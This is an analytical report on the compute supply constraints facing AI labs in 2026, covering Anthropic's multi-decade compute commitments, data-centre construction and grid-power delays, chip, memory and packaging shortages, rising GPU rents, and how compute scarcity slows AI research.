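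EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the $900.9 billion is spread over almost twenty years. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion, 8% of the total, in the twelve months after September 2026, and another $381 billion or so by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are still 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate.

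Some of this money may never be paid. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic classed $213.8 billion of its commitments as terminable or dependent on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, a site or a permit. It expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitments to Lambda, another company that rents out AI chips, will end if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility.

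Suppliers will deliver the 14.8 GW in stages over several years. OpenAI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of that amount. Anthropic's total capacity may grow by less than 14.8 GW, because it may retire or give up other capacity in the meantime. It has already said that it wants to replace expensive short-term compute with long-term capacity as that arrives.

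### Deals that changed after signing

Changes so far have included withdrawals and delays, but the largest have increased Anthropic's commitments. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the Monarch campus in March 2026 and withdrew during the summer, leaving the site available to Anthropic. In October, Nscale and Anthropic were negotiating a second agreement of about the same size and price, according to Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026).

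Nscale's record gives some reason for caution about the schedule. Only about 25,000 of the 461,000 chips in its contracts were active at the end of August, and in October its Glomfjord data centre in Norway was six months late. Larger suppliers have had delays too. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. Anthropic warned in its November amendment that suppliers who depend on outside financing might deliver late, charge more, or deliver less than promised.

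Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft grew from $30 billion in November 2025 to $31.4 billion in the draft prospectus and $44.9 billion in the public one. Its maximum spending with SpaceX rose from about $45 billion in June to $84.5 billion in the draft prospectus and $120.5 billion in October. OpenAI, by contrast, has discussed revising its capacity plans for 2027, though this does not mean it has cancelled a contract.

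### What the commitments do to a lab's freedom to slow down

The disclosed terms don't require Anthropic to train new models. It could stop a training run and use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, and its minimum payments would stay the same. The financial danger comes from slower revenue growth. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, while many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If a competitor's models became better than Anthropic's during a pause in training, Anthropic could lose revenue and still owe the minimum payments.

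If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year and it had no other expenses, it could almost cover the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months from revenue alone. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, its commitments average about $117 billion a year, which would leave a gap of roughly $49 billion a year. The $131.9 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September would fill that gap for about two and a half years. Salaries and other costs would shorten this period, while cancelled contracts and money from new shares would extend it.

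A pause of a few months therefore looks affordable, provided customers stay. Several years without growth would be much harder.

Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Google has offered up to $20 billion more. Part of that is subject to revenue targets, and Google can defer that part if Anthropic misses them. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. A lab that slowed down enough to miss such targets could lose access to money when it needed it.

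Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That should protect it if sales disappoint. But he said this before Anthropic signed most of the contracts described here, and the company's expectations have presumably risen since.

The capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX is the easiest for it to give up. After the non-cancelable periods end, Anthropic could give notice and save about $37 billion a year. Other companies could then rent the same chips, or SpaceX could train its own models on them. Anthropic would have less compute, but AI development as a whole might not slow down at all.

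## How fast can data centres be built and powered?

Much of the capacity in these contracts depends on unfinished data centres. A large one usually takes one to three years to build, and in many parts of the United States the wait for a grid connection is longer.

### From land to first use

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* traces the construction of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, through satellite images, permits and company statements. Crews began clearing land in May 2024. In August the developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant on the site and got it six days later, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The first two buildings started to go up in September, and Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December.

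The site already had a substation, which lowers the voltage of electricity from transmission lines, so Crusoe did not have to wait for one. The substation dated from 2022 and was expanded in 2024 to supply the first two buildings. By June 2025 Building 1 had its chillers, and Oracle, which owns the chips, was delivering the first racks. Epoch AI assumes that Oracle needed about three months to bring some 50,000 chips into service. On that assumption, the building was fully operational in late September 2025, 16 months after land clearing began.

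Many of these steps overlapped. That September, crews were fitting chillers to Building 3, Building 4 had its roof, five gas turbines were in place, and a second substation of 1 GW was unfinished. OpenAI could use the first building more than a year before the last one was ready.

Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that a building's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, and cites the property firm JLL's figure of four years for the average wait for power. Epoch AI assumes that the work remaining once the roof is on takes 150 days, unless cooling or power equipment is late.

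| Step | Typical time | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Days to several years | Design and equipment orders |
| Grid connection and substation | Four years on average, up to seven | All other steps |
| Building shell | 18–24 months | On-site power plant, chip orders |
| Cooling, wiring, chips and network | About five months after the roof | Construction of neighbouring buildings |

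Because the steps overlap, the slowest one determines when a data centre can open. If a developer applied for a grid connection and started building on the same day, and the connection took the average time, the finished building would have no power for about two years.

### How long the largest sites took

The table uses Epoch AI's records to compare the three largest AI data centres: Abilene, the Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses (listed as *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*), and SpaceX's second site in Memphis (listed as *Colossus 2*). All the figures are estimates. The gigawatt dates refer to facility power and assume an overhead of 20% at the Amazon site and 40% at the other two.

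| Site | Construction began | First use | Reached 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | June 2026 (16 months) | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) | 1,037 MW |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (29 months) | 824 MW |

In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) concluded that gigawatt sites could take two years or less to build. Of these three sites, only Colossus 2 has done so, and it had a head start because SpaceX's AI company bought an existing warehouse. The company also put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Across a larger group of sites, the time between construction and operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the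 race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

These dates could easily be wrong by a month or two. Satellite images rarely show when chips start running, so Epoch AI often infers it from the age of a roof. Its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The database includes planned sites only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so its build times leave out projects that spend years in a grid queue and never break ground.

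The next table compares earlier expectations with later evidence. The Abilene date comes from the developer's building permits. The others are outside forecasts reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a later Epoch AI dataset and Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

| Site and stage | Expected | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
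| Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Colossus 2, first gigawatt | Around the end of 2025 | June 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Buildings 17 and 18 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus (Ohio), 1 million H100-equivalents | October 2026 | 770,000 in late November |
| Microsoft Fairwater (Wisconsin), completion | September 2027 | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion (Louisiana), first phase | January 2028 | January 2028 |

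Most of the delays are between two and eight months. The two-month figure for Abilene may be too low, since Cleanview reports that Buildings 3 and 4 were still not online in June. Crusoe also announced in September 2025 that its first phase of two buildings was live, but satellite images still showed construction equipment around the second. Epoch AI estimates that the second building came online in December.

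### Why power takes longer than buildings

Before connecting a data centre that needs as much electricity as a city, a utility has to study whether its lines and power plants could supply the site at the busiest hours of the year, and then build whatever is missing. After 2022, requests arrived faster than utilities could handle them. Cleanview reports that the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests.

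*Thinking fast, building slow*, by the German insurer Allianz, puts US grid connection requests at 1.84 terawatts, more than all the country's power plants can generate. Much of this will never be built, but every request adds to the queue. To meet projected demand, the country would need about 8,000 km of new high-voltage lines a year, roughly ten times what it builds now. In early 2026, the Department of Energy invoked emergency powers to deal with the strain on the grid.

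National electricity demand is growing much more slowly than these numbers suggest. The US Energy Information Administration expects it to rise by 1.7% in 2026 and 2.9% in 2027, according to the World Economic Forum. Gramlich, a grid expert, told Fortune (2026) that data centres account for about half of the growth, and electric vehicles, heating and new factories for the rest. But data centres concentrate their demand in a few regions. PJM, the grid operator that serves about a fifth of Americans, is preparing proposals to close a widening gap between supply and demand. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

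Equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The wait for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient kind that utilities prefer, has reached seven years. Their three main manufacturers lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the 2000s, and Cleanview found that they plan little expansion this time. Transformers, which a site needs whether it uses grid power or its own generators, can take several years to arrive.

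### Ways to get power sooner

Many developers have turned to on-site power, mostly from gas, because it can be set up very quickly. Ostrovsky cites a 140 MW data centre that SpaceXAI powered with gas turbines and brought online in 122 days. At Abilene, Crusoe avoided the wait for combined-cycle turbines by buying smaller ones derived from jet engines. Another OpenAI partner, Vantage, ordered more than 670 piston engines with a combined capacity of 2.58 GW for a site in Shackelford County, Texas. As developers rushed to buy these alternatives, the waits for them grew too.

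A site that relies on its own generators needs more generating capacity than its maximum demand, because some generators will be out of service at any time. The load from AI servers can also swing repeatedly by more than half of its maximum within a second. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre it serves. Even so, power and cooling faults took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter, according to reporting by The Information cited by Cleanview.

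On-site power also looks expensive. An empty data centre with a grid connection typically costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt, while Crusoe's chief executive put its cost at $19.2 billion with the gas plants included. The plants probably explain less than half of the difference. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of about $3.5 billion for a gas plant large enough to run a 1 GW site. The rush to build may explain the rest. Crusoe had thousands of people working around the clock, and an OpenAI engineer said its "fail and iterate" approach had not been cheap.

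Batteries can absorb the swings in load and cover short interruptions, but most run down within hours, so they can't replace a power plant. If batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, one that could run a 1 GW site for an hour would cost $100 million. SpaceX's AI business bought $430 million of Tesla batteries in 2025, according to Cleanview. The IEA thinks data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of battery capacity by 2030.

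Using less power at peak hours would be much cheaper than opening late. Grids are built for a few very busy hours and have spare capacity for most of the year. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down during the busiest hours, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. For a site that otherwise runs at full power, that equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. At the rent Anthropic agreed with Nscale, 22 idle hours would waste about $40 million of capacity at a 1 GW site, while opening a month late would waste about $1.3 billion.

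Few data centres cut their power use at short notice yet. An operator would have to pause training or slow its answers to customers, and the utility would have to trust it to do so. The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to sites that accept such cuts.

A developer can also go where power is easier to get. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state, and Epoch AI attributes its appeal to abundant gas and lighter regulation. Texas has also added solar power quickly, with maximum output on its main grid rising from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Finding 30 GW abroad is harder, since that is about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's.

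A lab could also split one training run across several sites. Epoch AI's research collection *AI energy use* includes a design for a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch's researchers expect labs to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

### Anthropic's purchase of gas generators

In late September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, the Financial Times reported, citing a person who knew about the deal. According to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, had ordered the machines from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but later took over the orders and the work needed to install the generators. Neither company has confirmed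 the deal, and it isn't known where the generators will go.

Hong (2026) reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* that the generators should become available over the next two years. By the end of that period, about four years will have passed since OnePWR ordered them, which is as long as the average wait for grid power. Anthropic will wait half as long because it took over OnePWR's place in the queue. The deal doesn't increase the number of generators Caterpillar makes, so another buyer may have to wait longer.

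With the extra capacity the IEA recommends, 1.7 GW of generators could reliably supply a data centre of 1.0 to 1.3 GW. If overhead is 40%, that leaves 0.7 to 0.9 GW of IT power. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centre and its chips would cost $27 to $35 billion, so the generators would add 10 to 13% to the cost. Renting the same capacity at Nscale's price would cost about $1 billion a month. On these illustrative figures, the generators would be worth buying if they let Anthropic open the site about three months sooner, although fuel would add to the cost.

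EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic named access to electricity as a limit on data-centre expansion in several markets, including the United States. The company also told investors that it tries to secure data-centre space early and choose chips later, because the space takes longer to arrive and costs less. Buying generators before announcing a site for them fits that approach. The purchase addresses access to electricity, but not the competition for gas and pipelines, which the company expects to increase where on-site plants are feasible.

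### Will power stop growth?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Epoch AI's researchers disagree. Ostrovsky argues that power costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too.

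The arithmetic supports Ostrovsky on cost. A 1 GW site that draws 70% of its maximum on average uses about 6.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Even at 15 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly the average US price, the bill would be $0.9 to $1.2 billion, against about $16 billion to rent a gigawatt at Nscale's price. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by less than a tenth. Building on-site power as expensively as Crusoe did would add about a fifth to the cost of a data centre and its chips. Six to eight months of earlier use would repay that extra cost.

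Whether the money saves time is less clear. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs on grid power, started less than four months before Abilene but passed 1 GW about eight months before it. Cleanview takes this as evidence that OpenAI's bet on private power plants has not worked so far. But the comparison starts with land clearing, so it leaves out any time Amazon had already spent waiting for its grid connection. A company without a connection in 2024 could not have copied New Carlisle's schedule. Abilene's later delays also had causes other than power. Its power plant looked complete in March 2026, but Buildings 5 to 8 still needed interior work in July.

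Power did not stop data centre growth in 2026. The largest site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and the IEA found through satellite tracking that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. If a power shortage were setting the pace for the whole industry, this growth should have slowed by now. It might still have been even faster with unlimited power.

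The forecasts for 2030 differ more. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by then if current trends continue. In its central projection, the IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres worldwide to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year, half the 2025 growth rate. The IEA says bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely, but it counts chip and memory shortages among them, so its forecast is only partly a judgement about power.

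On-site gas alone could not support 100 GW. The IEA expects it to supply 15 to 27 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States, and only about a fifth of the planned American projects have started clearing land or building. Nuclear power will probably contribute little by then. Data-centre operators have conditional agreements for 45 GW of small reactors, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but the industry has not yet commercialised them. Most of the growth would therefore have to come through the grid, which makes the 76 GW that peak-hour cuts could free up very important. If utilities and data centres can't agree on how to use that capacity, CSIS's view will look much stronger in a few years.

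### Local opposition and government limits

Money helps less when a government refuses permission. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to Project Jupiter, a planned Stargate campus of more than 2 GW. Environmental groups are also asking the federal energy regulator to extend the public comment period, which could delay the project by years. In New Jersey, the developer of a data centre for Microsoft arranged to buy 400 MW of engines from a ship-engine maker, but opponents have repeatedly blocked the project's air permit. If the developer has to apply for a "major" permit instead, that would also take years. Both developers chose on-site power to avoid waiting for the grid, but then needed approvals that a grid connection would not have required.

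Voters have also become hostile to data centres. They backed tighter limits in at least 46 of about 50 local US ballot measures on data centres in 2026, according to Ballotpedia figures reported by EconoTimes. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI had planned at most 0.3 GW, banned future data centres. Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, are fighting a 1.4 GW Stargate campus where foundation work had begun by April, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Some communities have temporarily banned construction, and lawsuits now claim that these bans are unconstitutional, according to a headline that Faster, Please! listed in August.

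Opponents complain mainly about electricity bills and pollution. The evidence on bills is mixed. States with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025, before the recent jump in wholesale prices. Anthropic has promised to cover any increases in consumers' bills that its data centres cause. The evidence of local pollution is stronger. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after SpaceXAI installed gas turbines.

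So far, opposition has affected planned capacity far more than operating capacity. OpenAI said in April, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that it had already secured more than the 10 GW it wanted in the United States by 2029. But only one of its seven US Stargate sites, Abilene, was operating that month, with about 0.3 GW of facility power. The largest data centres running today broke ground in 2024 or early 2025, before the 2026 votes. If new sites also take two to three years to build, most projects blocked by those votes would have opened in 2028 or later.

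## Are chips, memory or money tighter limits than power?

For the industry as a whole, chips were probably scarcer than power in 2026, although the position differed between companies and sites.

A data centre needs chips and power in roughly fixed proportions, so the scarcer one determines how much computing it can do. At 478 GB200 chips per megawatt, 100 MW of IT power can run 47,800 chips. An owner with only 30,000 chips would leave about 37 MW unused, so more power would not help. An owner with 60,000 could not run about 12,200 of them without more power.

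Unused chips or data centre space are therefore the most direct evidence of which input is the tightest limit. Companies leave chips in warehouses when they lack power or buildings, and leave racks empty in powered halls when they lack chips. They rarely disclose either. Meta came close in 2026, when it decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it could not buy new servers fast enough. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), links that decision to a memory shortage.

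Queues are easier to observe, but they exaggerate demand because buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he believed each customer's forecast but not the total.

Chip rental prices can also be misleading. They cover chips that are already installed and powered, so they rise when either chips or power are in short supply. Component prices help to distinguish the two shortages.

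### From wafer to finished chip

TSMC prints circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cuts them into logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the arithmetic. Memory companies stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the logic dies with data. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging, mostly using its CoWoS technique.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before it ships. Installation adds six weeks to six months, so a chip made in an existing factory takes roughly five to ten months to go from wafer to use. Building a new factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer.

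In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but other buyers had hardly any packaging or HBM for them to take. TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity about fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. These are all estimates, since TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity.

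Logic wafers also became scarce when newer chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's latest TPUs, moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The 12% figure includes older 5-nanometre lines, so it understates how crowded the newer lines became. CNAS reports that the 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year, and that TSMC delayed maintenance to increase output. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for extra capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom. In March 2026 Nvidia shifted capacity it had planned to use for older chips for China to Vera Rubin chips.

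TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned size, but TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that it made an exception for its 3-nanometre process. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports that new 3-nanometre factories should start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan and again in Taiwan in 2028. TSMC also raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but most of that money can't produce chips before 2027.

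Packaging remained a problem. In spring 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis called it "tight but easing", but in July Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed competition from a rival technique. Analysts had reportedly already cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of packaging.

Even so, output grew quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled, rising faster than the chip count because the newer chips were more powerful. Worldwide, the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, before growth slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction,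 so they are better evidence of the trend than of any one quarter.

### Memory

Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's HBM. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted many of them. The survivors lost money on memory in 2023 and 2024 and cut their investment in new factories, which is one reason supply was so short two years later.

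HBM also takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves a company with much less capacity for phone and computer memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, or 80% of its revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its contracts with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and it expects the shortage to last through 2030. The company told investors that its memory was effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The signed contracts are better evidence than these statements because they usually run for five years and include deposits. The "sold out" claim also counts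 deals still under negotiation, and the demand figure may include duplicate orders.

Some customers also plan to use HBM with 8 layers instead of 12, so that they can build more chips from the same supply. Denser memory dies would make up for much of the lost capacity. Chip designers would have little reason to use fewer layers if memory were plentiful.

TSMC holds its prices down and decides who gets wafers partly by allocation, so its prices understate the shortage. Wei said that customers could not survive if TSMC suddenly charged four or five times as much. SK hynix's operating margin of 80%, compared with TSMC's 58.7%, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that memory is the scarcer input.

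SK hynix is still preparing in case demand falls short. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, report that the company will put up factory buildings early but open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires.

### What happened to rental prices

The hourly rent for an AI chip normally falls as better chips arrive, but in early 2026 it rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives a 40% rise for the older H100. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reported in April that the cloud company CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. He also quotes OpenAI's finance chief on the "very tough trades" her company had to make because of the shortage.

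Newer chips became more expensive too, though the published figures vary widely.

| Chip and type of price | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, approximate market rate | Just under $2 (January 2026) | $2 to $3 (summer 2026) |
| H100, median on-demand rate | — | $3.38 (August 2026) |
| B200, Silicon Data index | About $4.40 (January 2026) | Over $5.04 (mid-March 2026) |
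| B200, spot market | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) |
| B200, median on-demand rate | — | $6.22 (August 2026) |

The market rates come from Digital Citizen, the on-demand rates from Akash Network (2026), a company that sells chip rentals, and the spot prices from Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*. Comparing one row with another would be misleading because the price depends on how long the customer commits to renting. The B200's two March prices differ by a factor of more than two. Still, the rent rose in every row that has two prices.

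GPU rental prices were still rising in the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices from October 1, by about 17% for the H100 and 21% for the newer B300, according to Kavout's *Why are NVIDIA H100 GPU rental prices surging by 40%*. Labs with long contracts avoided much of the increase, but had to pay the new prices for any capacity they added at short notice.

### When money becomes the limit

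Worldwide capital spending on AI was heading for about $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI estimates that this spending consumed most of the operating profit of the large cloud companies. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the five together would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

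Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year. If the worldwide total grew at that rate from $1 trillion, it would reach $2.9 trillion after two years. Unless profits grew as fast, outside investors would have to provide much of the increase.

Money does not appear to have been the main limit in 2026. Buyers accepted higher prices and longer contracts, whereas a shortage of money would probably have left chips unsold and lowered rents. Money was already a limit for some companies, such as Nscale, which had no committed financing for the data centre it had promised to Anthropic.

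The fall in AI and chip shares in autumn 2026 disrupted at least one plan to raise money. SK hynix stopped considering a share sale for Solidigm, its American storage subsidiary, and its chief executive cited volatile markets and falling chip share prices. SK hynix hardly needed the cash, since it planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 and to increase its capital spending substantially in 2027. TSMC also kept its 2026 budget unchanged in October.

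These are two of the most profitable companies in the supply chain, so they would be among the last to run short of money. A loss-making data-centre developer depends much more on investors' confidence. Both companies' statements also date from October, which is too early to show whether lenders became more cautious later in the autumn.

### Ordering compute before demand is known

Demand can grow faster than anyone can build data centres, and chip factories take even longer to build, so a lab has to order most of its compute long before it knows how much customers will want. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May.

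Suppose a lab must decide now how much compute to rent two years from now. Each dollar of compute lets it earn two dollars from customers, if there is enough demand. Demand will be either $50 billion or $200 billion a year, with equal probability. The table shows what the lab would have left after paying for compute, ignoring salaries and other costs. All the figures are illustrative.

| Compute ordered, per year | If demand is $50 billion | If demand is $200 billion | Unserved demand in the strong case |
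|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | $150 billion |
| $50 billion | $0 | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| $100 billion | –$50 billion | $100 billion | $0 |

All three orders leave $25 billion on average, but they carry very different risks. With $30 billion in the bank, a lab that orders $100 billion of compute runs out of money in about seven months if demand is weak. The $25 billion order is safe, but if demand is strong, the lab turns away three quarters of its potential business, and some of those customers may never come back.

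An extra dollar of compute is worth ordering if the probability of needing it is greater than its cost divided by the revenue it would bring. In this example the threshold is one half. If the lab could recover half the rent on unwanted chips by letting someone else use them, the threshold would drop to one third. Finding someone to take the chips would have been easy in mid-2026, when rents were rising, but it would be much harder in a slump, when other labs would be trying to get rid of chips too.

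Chip makers face the same problem with longer delays. TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the boom. During the pandemic, chip makers had expanded to meet orders that turned out to be partly duplicates, which left them with excess capacity. In January 2026 Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. Deposits and minimum payments shift some of this risk to buyers, which makes it more dangerous for a lab to order too much.

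### Which limit was binding in each year

CNAS concludes that packaging was the binding constraint in 2023 and that power was the most common one in 2024 and 2025. Its source for the claim about power is the CSIS report on electricity, which assumes a power shortage from the start. That report was also published in March 2025, too early to cover most of that year. Power is still more likely than packaging to have been the main constraint in 2024, partly because TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity that year, but the evidence is thin.

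In 2025, the tightest limit depended on the company. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern late in the year, but AI chips were already using nearly all the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so designers could not have made many more even with unlimited power. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production at the end of 2025.

The evidence that chips are the tighter limit is much stronger in 2026. Wei said in January that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers, not power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February that it was chips again, and OpenAI's chief operating officer said in March that it was memory. Such statements can be self-serving, since a buyer who complains of a shortage may persuade suppliers to build more. But memory prices, multi-year contracts and full production lines support them. Within chip production,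 wafers, memory and packaging were all so tight that it is hard to name one as the limit for the whole year.

TSMC did not want its chips to end up in storage for lack of power, so it sent teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centres. Wei reported in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. This is useful evidence, though TSMC wants investors to believe that demand will continue.

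SK hynix expects the power capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold and chips do 40% more work per watt, the power needed will grow about 1.8-fold. Chips would then remain scarcer than power in 2027, unless much of the secured power arrives late.

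## How much does a shortage of compute slow AI progress?

A lab that loses half of its research compute probably slows by less than half at first. The slowdown grows as AI models take over more of the research, because they also need compute. Published estimates vary widely, partly because labs don't disclose how much compute their experiments use.

With more compute for a training run, a lab can train a bigger model or use more data. Researchers use experiments, mostly smaller runs, to learn which changes are worth including. Labs also spend compute on synthetic data and on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. AI agents that write code or analyse results for a lab need chips too, so a lab with more compute can run more of them at once.

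A shortage of compute for training, experiments or running AI systems that do research can hold back the other two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each as a separate possible bottleneck. For example, a lab could have thousands of agents proposing improvements but too few chips to test them.

### Why a shortage hits experiments first

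Final training runs, as Denain and Wu found, take only a small share of research compute.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion (estimated) | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million (disclosed) | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million (disclosed) | 22.6% |

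For the two Chinese companies, they started with the number of operations each released model needed. They converted operations into chip-hours by assuming pretraining used 15 to 35% of the chips' peak speed, then priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. Because a lab pays for a model's development months before releasing it, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

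MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on research for those models. The estimates also measure spending rather than computing operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

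If OpenAI had lost half of its research compute in 2024, it could still have done the same final training runs, but it would have had to cut all other uses of that compute by about 55%. Its next models might have looked almost unaffected. Later models would have been worse, because they would have lacked improvements that nobody had been able to test.

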